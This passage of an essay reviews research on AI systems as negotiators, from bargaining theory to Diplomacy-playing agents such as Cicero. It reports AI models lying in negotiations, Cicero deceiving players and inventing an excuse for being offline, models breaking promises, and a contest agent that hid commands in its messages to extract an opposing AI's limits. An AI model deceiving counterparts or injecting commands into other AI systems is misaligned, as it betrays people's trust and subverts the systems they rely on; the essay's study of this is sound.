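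### The value of seeming stubborn

A flexible negotiator may profit from being mistaken for a stubborn one. The economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul modelled this in 2000. In their model, as Fanning and Wolitzky explain in their survey, each side has a small chance of being someone who will never accept less than a fixed demand. Everyone else can imitate such people for a while and then give in.

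The result is a war of attrition. Suppose Dekker demands a share *α*₁ and Holt demands *α*₂, and together these add up to more than the whole. By holding out a little longer, Dekker delays the 1 − *α*₂ that Holt is offering. If he gives in first, she gains the difference between her demand and his offer, which is *α*₁ + *α*₂ − 1. She is indifferent between waiting and conceding when he gives in at the rate

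*λ*₂ = *r*₁(1 − *α*₂) / (*α*₁ + *α*₂ − 1),

where *r*₁ is the rate at which delay costs her. As time passes without a concession, each looks more likely to be truly stubborn. The one whose reputation grows more slowly has to make up for it by giving in at the very start with some probability.

If each week of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10% for both sides, both demand 60%, and each has a 1% chance of being truly stubborn, the standoff can last up to 23 weeks. Dekker's expected value is only 40, which she could have had by conceding on the first day. If she demands 50% instead, there is about a 60% chance that Holt gives in immediately, and her expected value rises to 46. She does better by asking for less because a rival loses less by giving in to a moderate demand and so has less reason to wait.

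An adviser could calculate this and tell her to moderate her demand. Supplying the 1% is harder because it depends on what Holt believes about her character. If he knows that she follows a machine's advice, he may well conclude that she isn't stubborn at all. Fanning and Wolitzky report that as true stubbornness becomes very rare, the division approaches the one that patience alone would produce, provided people might be stubborn about a wide enough range of demands.

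Pretending to be stubborn can be pointless when the other side has an outside option. If Holt would leave once he was convinced that Dekker would never move, she gains nothing by convincing him. People follow this logic only roughly. In an experiment by Embrey and colleagues that Fanning and Wolitzky describe, subjects who might be facing a stubborn computer imitated its demands more often than subjects who knew they faced a person. But many still asked for an equal split, and agreements took longer than the theory predicts. When Heggedal and colleagues added outside options, subjects pretended to be stubborn less often but walked out too often, so the bargaining was no more efficient. An adviser could probably have helped some of these subjects avoid obvious mistakes.

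### Resolve in simulated nuclear crises

Language models can now simulate resolve themselves, at least in games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Newer models have since replaced all three. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

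The games gave some support to the idea that resolve can matter more than weapons. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had more nuclear weapons than its opponents but acted with restraint throughout, and it lost all four it played against other models. In the games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six out of eight. Claude did worse with a deadline, winning two games out of six after winning all six without one. These numbers are small, and the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' other features.

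Claude managed its credibility much as Schelling might have advised. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At higher levels, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust. But Claude's success at reading opponents could also mislead it. In one game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

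Threats rarely made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those that involved nuclear use or worse. When the models de-escalated, they only reduced the level of violence. No model in the tournament ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender.

We can't infer much about Dekker's prospects from these games. The models played the leaders themselves, so nobody had to act on their advice, and they risked nothing by escalating, whereas a human leader who loses a real war may lose her country. In coalition talks, the parties gain only if someone eventually accepts an offer, so Dekker would do better with an adviser that could judge when to give up the agriculture ministry than with one that had the same habits as these models.

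### Changing the game

The limits described so far assume that the parties, issues and alternatives are fixed. The most persuasive argument that skill can achieve much more is that a really good negotiator changes them. The business negotiation experts David Lax and James Sebenius call their version of this approach "3-D negotiation". As Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes it, the first dimension is tactics at the table and the second is the design of the deal. The third is the setup, which means approaching the right parties in the right order, about the right interests, with the right consequences if they refuse.

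Sebenius, in *3-D Negotiation Strategy*, warns that even a negotiator who reads body language well and frames every offer skilfully can do badly if the talks are badly set up. Lax and Sebenius, in *3D Negotiation Three Dimensional World*, claim that a better setup can achieve results that tactics alone, "however skillful", cannot. They were promoting their own method, which they say they developed from practical experience and academic work, but simple arithmetic supports their basic point. Each row below changes one thing about the original talks between Dekker and Holt.

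| Situation | Total value | Dekker's option | Holt's option | Dekker's share if they split the surplus | Most she can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original talks | 100 | 20 | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| Dekker finds another partner | 100 | 40 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Holt loses his other partner | 100 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| They add issues to the deal | 130 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 80 |

If Dekker finds a better alternative, the least she would accept rises, but the most she can get stays at 50. To raise that limit, she has to make Holt's alternative worse or make the deal more valuable. Both changes help her equally, but Holt gets 50 if he loses his other partner and 80 if they add issues. Adding issues is therefore much less likely to make an enemy of him.

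Negotiators can create value by trading across issues that they care about to different degrees. Holt may badly want a shipyard contract that Dekker's voters hardly notice, while Dekker wants a rural railway that costs Holt's voters little. Trained people miss some of these trades even when all the issues are listed for them. In a job-offer exercise that Zhu and colleagues ran with 23 pairs of business students, the average pair achieved 87% of the greatest possible joint surplus. The best possible deal would have given them about 14% more to share. The room for improvement could be larger in politics, where nobody gives the negotiators a list of issues.

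Adding issues can also rescue talks over something that seems impossible to divide. Fearon mentions that Mafia families apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid wars, and that President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. Clever solutions still have to be acceptable. Before the Franco-Prussian War, nobody seems to have proposed that the two candidates for the Spanish throne take turns, and Fearon thinks the idea would have violated too many conventions to be workable at home.

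An advice-only AI is much better suited to this kind of work than to supplying resolve. Finding an overlooked partner, or noticing that two parties want different things from the same bill, mostly takes information and imagination, and Dekker can use the result without changing her character. A far better adviser would have its best chance here of getting her more than her 31 seats would normally bring.

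Even so, most of the changes depend on other people. Dekker improves her outside option only if a third party is willing to govern with her, and that party will want something in return. She weakens Holt's only if his other possible partner turns him down. He can also make the same moves against her. Muthoo notes that if a husband and wife both work hard to make divorce more attractive, they may end up with no reason to stay married. If Dekker and Holt both raised their outside options to 55, they would have no coalition left to bargain over.

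Small gains might also compound over many deals. If each deal left Dekker 2% stronger for the next one, her strength would double in about 35 deals. Gains compound only if she can use them as bargaining power in later negotiations. A ministry might provide that power by giving her jobs to hand out and a record to run on, but a favourable clause in a housing bill probably would not. Gains that don't help in the next negotiation just add up, so fifty improvements of 2% would be worth about one extra deal.

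Suppose her gains from each deal with Holt do strengthen her position in the next, adding one point to her outside option and taking one from his. At first she gets 35 and he gets 65. After twenty deals her option is worth 40 and his 30, so an even split of the surplus gives her 55, and her ceiling has risen from 50 to 70. This counts against the claim that positions cap the gains from skill, because skill has gradually changed the positions.

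Holt can do the same calculation. If he keeps making deals with Dekker, his share falls by one point each time and averages about 45 over forty deals. He could have had 50 each time by going to his other partner at the start. Dekker might promise not to use her growing strength against him, but he can't hold her to it. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem* and uses it to explain why a declining state may attack a rising one even though both would prefer a lasting settlement. The more clearly Holt sees that Dekker's adviser is making her stronger, the more reason he has to leave while his alternative is still worth 50.

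## How AI systems negotiate against people

Dekker can get between 20 and 50 points from her talks with Holt, but bargaining theory does not determine how far a more skilled negotiator would move her within that range. Researchers have begun to measure this for AI, mostly by having an AI system negotiate directly. Because the system acts as a delegate, the results don't include any losses that might occur when a person has to act on its advice.

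### From exchanging numbers to conversation

Programs could bargain long before they could hold a conversation. Since 2010, researchers have entered them in the yearly International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, where they exchange offers on a fixed list of issues and each scores deals with a private formula. Some of the winners were less impressive than they looked. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) recounts that a strategy called MiCRO outperformed the strongest entrants from four of these competitions without learning or estimating its opponent's preferences. It succeeded by exploiting regularities in the artificial bargaining problems.

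In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues trained a program to bargain in English. In their task, "Deal or No Deal?", two negotiators divided a few objects, which they valued differently, without knowing each other's values. The program practised against itself and chose what to say by simulating how the rest of the conversation might go. Large language models can now do such tasks without special training.

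Companies including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone also use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Walmart began in 2022 with contracts that its staff could not have renegotiated one by one. This shows that AI negotiates cheaply, but not that it negotiates better than a good human negotiator, because many of those contracts would otherwise not have been negotiated.

### Business students against GPT-5

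In the main comparison with people, Zhu and colleagues had MBA students bargain by text with GPT-5, a 2025 model. The students were finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. Each side had private instructions stating what every outcome was worth to it and what it would get without a deal, and the two sides had up to six rounds to agree.

In one exercise, students each sold a property to GPT-5, negotiating only the price. Over the 68 sessions in the main analysis, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus, leaving the students 39.7%. In half of these sessions, GPT-5 had extra software that tracked what the student seemed to want and planned each round. The software did not significantly increase GPT-5's share, so the advantage came mostly from the model itself.

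GPT-5 clearly won, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because the students always sold and GPT-5 always bought. If buying was easier, some of the 60.3% is due to GPT-5's role rather than its skill at negotiating.

The other exercise was a negotiation over a job offer with several issues, and here Zhu and colleagues assigned the roles at random. The students had just been coached to trade one issue against another. In 40 sessions they took an average of 53.8% of the surplus, against 46.2% for GPT-5 with its extra software, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27). A rough calculation from the *p*-value puts the students' true average between about 47% and 61%, so GPT-5 could have been slightly better than the students or much worse. The two exercises differed in the number of issues, the coaching and the roles, so it is unclear which of these explains why GPT-5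 did not keep its lead.

Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students did about as well as professional negotiators. Party leaders who have kept their positions through twenty years of coalition talks may still be better negotiators than either group.

The models did better at finding trades that benefit both sides. In a similar job exercise, two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96% of the maximum joint surplus, against 87% for pairs of students. Claude Opus 4.5, another 2025 model, achieved 80%. With the extra software, no model did significantly worse than the students. This fits the idea that an adviser could help Dekker most by spotting overlooked trades. However, two copies of one model may interpret each other's messages unusually well, and Dekker's adviser would not have that advantage with Holt.

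### Lying, reputation and the share won

Zhu and colleagues also had 13 models negotiate with one another. They used AI judges, checked against human ratings, to look for lies in the transcripts. Without the extra software, the lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grok 4 bargained competitively with a lie rate of 11%.

Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share of the surplus, by about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference in lying. Models whose reputations the judges rated above their opponents' tended to get a smaller share, by about 1.8 points per standard deviation. These are correlations between models that differ in many other ways, so they don't prove that a given negotiator would gain by lying.

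Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of lying was 23% in exercises with several issues and 50% in the price negotiation. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 6% to 47%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a seller haggling over a price relies on claims that nobody can check, such as an offer from another buyer.

GPT-5.2 had one of the highest lie rates and one of the best reputations, which is possible when the parties deal with each other for only six rounds. If Dekker lied about having an offer from another party, Holt would find out within a week and remember it at the next budget. The measured gain from lying, already small, therefore probably overstates what she could expect.

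### When one side has the better model

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when people bargain through AI systems of different quality. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude which belongings they wanted to sell and what they wanted to buy, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents then haggled with one another without asking anybody for approval. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees carried out the trades from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

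For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The mean price was about $20, so the better model was worth roughly an eighth of the price to either a buyer or a seller. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

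The people who did worse didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Among the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce.

A loss in coalition talks is easier to notice than a loss in the sale of a used snowboard. It is hard to say what a used snowboard should cost, and few people mind losing $2.50 to a colleague. When Dekker and Holt publish a coalition agreement, Holt's party will count the ministries that afternoon, so Dekker probably couldn't keep winning without alarming anyone.

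In retail bargaining, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have if both agents had been equally capable, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. But a better model does not always bring a better price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found that the maker of the model could matter more than its general ability. The study ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini. In each negotiation, a buyer who privately knew the demand for a product bargained with a seller over quantity and payment.

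More capable models created more value and avoided bad mistakes. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did. But despite its general ability, Alibaba's strongest model was a poor seller, keeping only 27% of the surplus against the other companies' best models.

Liang and Xu also varied how much each side lost from delay, and told both sides the figures. In their experiment, these losses accounted for 90% of the variation in the split. The models' capability, the buyer's type and who went first together accounted for the other 10%. These proportions depend on how widely Liang and Xu varied each factor, so they can't be assumed to hold in other negotiations. Still, the result agrees with Rubinstein's model, in which patience determines the split between two competent bargainers.

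### How much better the newest models are

The AI systems in these tests are all about a year old or older. The best evidence on late-2026 models comes from a tournament in which *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated 39 models on ten games. In one game, which the models played 28,326 times, two models bargained over items by exchanging proposals and messages. Each had hidden values for the items, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

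The ratings work as they do in chess. A player rated *d* points above another has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per match, counting a draw as half a win. The last column of the table applies this formula to the top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Model | Bargaining rating | Expected score of Gemini 4 Carbon against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 317 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 274 | 56% |
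| Claude Fable 5.2 | 252 | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 246 | 60% |
| o3 | 187 | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 126 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 86% |

The newest models are better at bargaining, but the older GPT-5.5 came second, ahead of several later models. The gap between the best and worst models was smaller in bargaining than in any of the other nine games. In some of the board games it was more than 1,000 points, so the worst model would win fewer than one game in 300 against the best. In bargaining, the worst model would win about one in seven.

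A narrow spread in the ratings could mean that bargaining skill has a low ceiling, that luck with the hidden values often decides who does better, or that the models had similar training. The ratings also count only who won each match, not how much either side gained.

No people took part. But GPT-5.2, which is slightly newer than the model that beat the students on price, ranked fifth from the bottom. If the ratings carry over at all to bargaining with people, today's best models would probably take more than 60% from the same students, though we can only guess how much more.

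### What good instructions add

Negotiators differ in manner as well as ability, and an AI negotiator's manner is easy to change. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so only the instructions differed. The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times, over a chair, a lease and a job. According to MIT Sloan, the version published in the journal PNAS in 2026 covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

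Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and pursuit of one's own interest). Warm agents reached agreement more often. In the negotiations with several issues, this earned them more points overall, because a failed negotiation earns very little. But they got less than colder agents from the deals they reached. Dominant agents got more from their deals but created less value for the two sides together.

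The better manner for Dekker would depend on how much she would lose if the talks failed. If the talks with Holt are her only route into government, a warm approach may be worth slightly worse terms because it makes a deal more likely. If another partner is available, she can take a harder line.

The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made the opposing AI reveal its limits. It then answered every offer worse than those limits with "how am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents' satisfaction was among the lowest 4% in the competition. The hidden commands wouldn't work on Holt, but they might work on an AI system if his staff paste Dekker's letters into it.

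The agent that won overall had instructions to prepare thoroughly before saying anything. It had to work out its priorities, the value of each item, its limits, the other side's likely aims and a strategy, and keep all of this from its opponent. It ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, the 99th for value created and the 97th for its opponents' satisfaction. Dekker could get this kind of help before the meeting, without bringing the adviser into the room.

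In Project Deal, by contrast, people who told their agents to bargain aggressively got no significantly better prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices they had set. But these participants gave a few words of guidance in an interview of less than ten minutes, whereas the competitors spent days testing and revising a strategy. Project Deal also had far fewer negotiations, which made a small effect harder to detect.

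### Where AI negotiators fail

In theory, a negotiator who knows what the other side wants can gain a lot. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use that knowledge. Two copies of a model negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some trials, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

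The models interpreted the list correctly and referred to it early in their reasoning, but used it mainly to accommodate the other side. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better than in trials without a list, and the seller did worse. The seller conceded what the buyer valued without asking for enough in return. The final terms depended much more on the first price mentioned than on what the two sides valued. Cosentino and colleagues had the models name a concession and a demand before each offer, but this didn't make the agreements more efficient.

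This is a serious weakness in an adviser, which might correctly tell Dekker that Holt badly wants the shipyard contract and then suggest that she open by offering it. Cosentino and colleagues used Qwen3-235B and repeated the work with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. A human politician might also make up for this weakness, since most party leaders already know to ask for something in return.

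*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found cruder errors. In its house sale, the seller would accept anything above $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, playing both sides, typically settled at $225,000, which gave the seller none of the surplus. Giving one side a better alternative or less time pressure had little effect on the models, which opened with the same extreme offers.

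Shah and colleagues showed that a model can produce fluent bargaining talk without recognizing who holds the stronger position. They also concluded that better models do not negotiate better. Their evidence can't support that conclusion because they tested only four small models, and later results contradict it.

Specialised programs can still beat general models at haggling over numbers. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues built a simulated freight market and tested nine language models against programs that used fixed rules, calculation or training on past negotiations. The language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs, and the other four were inconclusive. The study came out in November 2026, but all nine were old open models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. One of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1, failed mostly because it ran too slowly on the researchers'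 computer to answer within 90 seconds. The strongest, Llama 3.3, made the highest average profit of any participant on one side of the market, though its lead was not significant.

More recent models also accept worse prices than they could get. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran a simulated business for a year and bargained with simulated suppliers. On a scale where accepting a supplier's first quote scored 0.50, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.81 and the worst, Kimi K2.6, scored 0.60. None pushed prices down to the supplier's cost. The models almost never walked away. Only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal.

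### What carries over to politics

If advice let Dekker bargain as well as GPT-5 did against the students, she would take 60.3% of the 30-point surplus in her talks with Holt instead of half. That would bring her from 35 points to about 38. The gain might mean an extra junior minister, but it would not change who leads the government.

Coalition talks differ from the experiments in ways that could make this estimate too low or too high. In the experiments, each negotiator starts with a sheet that fixes what every outcome is worth. Holt has no such sheet, and he may not know how much he minds losing the interior ministry until his deputies start calling him. A persuasive negotiator could therefore change what he wants as well as what he accepts, which none of these tests allowed. The adviser would also have to guess at values that the experimenters gave the models.

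The stakes were also low. The students bargained over six rounds for course credit, feedback and a chance in a lottery. Party leaders have weeks, staff who check every figure, and careers to lose. More time and help would probably shrink any advantage the AI gained from quick calculation or from students' carelessness late in the term. They might do less to shrink an advantage in imagination, because Holt's staff could still fail to think of the railway.

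Most of the tests were single encounters, but politicians deal with the same people for years. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) cite research in which negotiators who were satisfied with one negotiation did better in the next, and other research in which success made negotiators overconfident. They leave open whether warmth gradually improves results by building trust, and whether dominance wins early but then breeds resentment. The little evidence on AI in repeated dealings is not encouraging. In *E-Commerce Bench*, 16 of the 18 models paid more on repeat purchases of the same item from the same supplier than a random reordering of their prices would predict.

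The largest difference is probably the number of parties. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested a program that had learned to sell freight services by practising in separate one-to-one negotiations. It did very well when sellers were scarce, but when customers were scarce and it had to compete with other sellers, it found a customer in only 16% of negotiations, down from 62% in a balanced market. In its training, a customer could not agree on a price with it and then choose a rival.

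Dekker could fail in the same way if she won every point against Holt in private talks, but he then gave the ministries to a third party that asked for less. People and models may also approach such situations differently. In a bargaining game with several players, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models accepted most offers, while people made concessions out of a sense of fairness, though their total gains could be similar. A party with 31 seats that accepted most offers would often be in government, but it would rarely get the best terms for joining.

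## Alliances and betrayal in the game of Diplomacy

In a parliament, a rival who dislikes Dekker's offer can make a deal with someone else. Tests with two negotiators don't allow for this, so researchers who study alliances have often used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the European powers before the First World War.

The map has 34 supply centres, each of which can maintain one army or fleet. Players start with three or four centres, and the first to hold 18 wins. Every turn they talk privately in pairs, and the rules don't require them to keep any promise they make. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once.

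All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province fails unless another unit supports it. The supporting unit can belong to any player. If Germany wants to take Belgium from France, England can promise the support of a fleet and then order the fleet to do something else.

Diplomacy is probably the closest thing to coalition politics that researchers can study in a laboratory. No player starts near a majority, and everyone needs partners who are also rivals. The players also start with roughly equal forces, so differences in skill should show up more clearly than in real politics.

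Many games end in a draw, often because the other players have agreed to stop a leader from reaching 18 centres. A common scoring rule then divides the points in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres. If five survivors hold 12, 8, 6, 4 and 4 centres, the leader has 35% of the centres but gets 52% of the points (144/276).

### How Cicero planned and talked

Meta's Cicero, introduced in 2022, was the first AI system to play the full game of Diplomacy at a human level. Programs had mastered chess and poker by playing against themselves, but a program that learns about alliances this way may develop habits that work only with copies of itself. One such program, DORA, was superhuman at a two-player version but ranked 32nd out of 43 in a tournament of seven-player games with people.

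Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how Cicero avoided this. Its planner assumed that players want to do well but also tend to play as people usually do. It predicted that player *i* would choose the plan *π*ᵢ that maximises

*u*ᵢ(*π*ᵢ, *π*₋ᵢ) − *λ* *D*(*π*ᵢ ‖ *τ*ᵢ).

Here *u*ᵢ is the result the player can expect, given everyone else's plans *π*₋ᵢ. *τ*ᵢ is what a typical person would do in that position after the same conversation, and *D* measures how far the player's plan departs from *τ*ᵢ. The larger *λ* is, the more the player keeps to typical behavior instead of pursuing the best expected result. Cicero used a smaller *λ* for itself than for its opponents.

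Conversation affected the planner through *τ*ᵢ. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. When England agreed without conditions, Cicero began to withdraw. When England agreed on condition that Cicero also vacate two provinces, Cicero moved its fleet away but kept its armies in place, because moving them would have exposed France to attack.

The planner then passed a set of moves for Cicero and its partner to a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games. The model wrote a message to fit those moves. Filters threw out messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan, or would have hurt Cicero's prospects, for example by telling a victim where Cicero would attack.

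Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation turns. It averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with the 14.3% that each of seven equal players would average, and ranked second among the 19 participants who had played at least five games. Its 82 opponents did not know they were playing against an AI, and only one mentioned suspecting it.

Cicero sometimes bargained well. In a test game, it and the person playing Turkey both wanted Tunis. Cicero suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead. When the player called these impossible targets, Cicero listed the moves that would capture Rome, and the player agreed. Dekker's adviser would do much the same if it found something Holt wanted more than the ministry Dekker was after.

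### Useful silences

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that it had a less attractive habit of going silent with players it planned to attack. Cicero's messages had to match its plans, so it generally didn't lie about what it was about to do. But every honest message it could write to its target would have revealed the planned attack, so the filter rejected them all.

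Cicero also stopped replying when an ally proposed a plan that suited Cicero less well than its own. On the next turn, it would often apologise for not seeing the message in time. Zijlstra said this worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't try it repeatedly on the same person.

Diplodocus, a related Meta system, played a form of Diplomacy in which players may not talk to each other. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 200-game tournament between two Diplodocus agents and 62 people. The agents ranked first and third, averaging 27% and 26% of the points, but the margins of error were too wide to prove that they were better than the best humans.

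Diplodocus could form an alliance and then break it without exchanging messages. In one game it played Italy against Zijlstra, who was playing Austria, and moved into one of his home provinces, which players normally treat as an act of war. It then built fleets, which were little threat to him, and repeatedly supported his units when they didn't need it. He took this as an offer of friendship and left his defenses slightly weak, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

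As Germany, Diplodocus built fleets instead of the usual armies, risking a French attack on its weak western border. Most French players left it alone because they didn't see a naval Germany as a threat. Players may turn down even good advice, however. Zijlstra, for example, has since copied some of Diplodocus's ideas but not this opening. He suspects it would improve his average, but he hates the thought of ruining a game he might otherwise have done well in.

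### Tactics or talk?

Diplodocus, playing without exchanging messages, won about as large a share of the points as Cicero did with unlimited conversation. The two faced different opponents, so the comparison is loose, but it raises the question of how much Cicero gained by talking.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. Cicero won 20 of them. It would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good, because it held 99 of the 168 seats.

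To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of talks. Persuasion counted as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that had not been in their plan. Software identified the suggestions and promises in the messages.

| | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
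| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Messages with a promise the sender then broke | 0.8% | 1.5% |

People were about twice as persuasive as Cicero. They also suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected one another, although it seems to have broken fewer promises than they did. The figures for broken promises in the last row are unreliable, because only about half of those the software flagged were real.

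In another test, seven copies of Cicero played one another, and only three of them could send messages. Across 180 games, those three gained about 0.2 more supply centres with the best form of communication than with random messages, a difference that could easily have been chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 more centres. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told USC Viterbi in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero was good because it "knows what moves to make" and that it struggled to be really convincing.

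Meta (2022) had claimed the opposite, that people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other people. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's players thought they were talking to a person, whereas players in the later study knew that some opponents were machines and could usually tell which. Some of Cicero's weakness at persuasion may therefore have been distrust of machines, which would matter less to Dekker because she does her own talking. Conversation also had less to add in the games between copies, since copies of one program can already predict one another fairly well.

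The evidence suggests that Cicero won mainly through tactics. That weakens it as an example of winning by social means, because moving armies well is not a social skill. But its tactics included predicting what six other players would do and which moves they would find acceptable. A party leader who could make such predictions would have an advantage even without becoming more charming.

### Was Cicero honest?

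Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues reviewed transcripts of its games and called it an expert liar. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. On another occasion, after a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

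Cicero's design may explain how both descriptions came about. Its messages had to match planned moves, but the planner chose those moves only for the current turn. For later turns, Cicero relied on a model that imitated human players, who make promises they don't keep. A promise to help if something happened later could therefore pass every check. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it led others to believe, regardless of what its designers intended.

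By this standard, Park and colleagues have the better case. Most of Cicero's messages may well have been true, but a few false ones at the right moments can decide a game. Cicero won the game that included the North Sea promise with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

### General-purpose models at the board

Cicero's language model was tiny by current standards, so its failures of persuasion are poor evidence about newer systems. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, wrote software that describes the board in text so ordinary language models can play the full game without special training. They tested models from 2025, each playing France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 were almost level at the top.

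When Duffy and colleagues banned talking, o3 pulled clearly ahead of Kimi-K2. In games with talking, other players had stayed on good terms with o3 even as its army grew, and the researchers suspected that these friendships held o3 back by making it reluctant to take its allies' territory. Twenty games per model are too few to confirm this. If the researchers are right, an adviser could be too good at keeping allies for Dekker's purposes.

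The models broke many promises. Duffy and colleagues used one copy of GPT-4o to pick out the promises and another to check whether the models kept them. By this count, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. All four models checked were much more likely to break a promise to support someone's units than a promise to stay neutral. Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes, since the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

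Duffy and colleagues also had a model play Turkey when every other power was its enemy, and told it how to win them over. Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. However, every target was the same small model, which was also easy to fool with a fake command from an administrator, and such a command would not work on a party leader.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a model to label eight tactics in the messages from about 4,000 games between people. All eight correlated positively with gaining supply centres, most strongly discussing specific moves (0.24) and building rapport (0.20). These correlations are weak, as even 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Causation may also run the other way, because a player who is doing well has more to discuss and more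 people who want to talk to them.

Li and colleagues then had three small models reply to messages from the same games. The models offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did. Training on messages from successful players made the models' style more human, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether the training helped them win.

Talk seems to matter more when the tactics are easy. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a simpler four-player conquest game with private talks and no binding promises. A typical AI player won 22.2% of its games, compared with 16.7% when it could negotiate with only one partner and 12.3% when it could not negotiate at all. Instructing it to deceive when necessary raised its win rate to 32.7%.

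People playing against three AI opponents won 41.5% of their games, which was not clearly different from the 44.6% that Gemini 3.1 Pro won from the same starting positions. But people promised military support in about one deal in sixteen, while Gemini made about one such promise for every two deals. People also rejected more offers and kept fewer of their agreements. The participants were students and staff at one university, most of them presumably new to the game, so matching them is much easier than beating experienced politicians.

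### What the game leaves out

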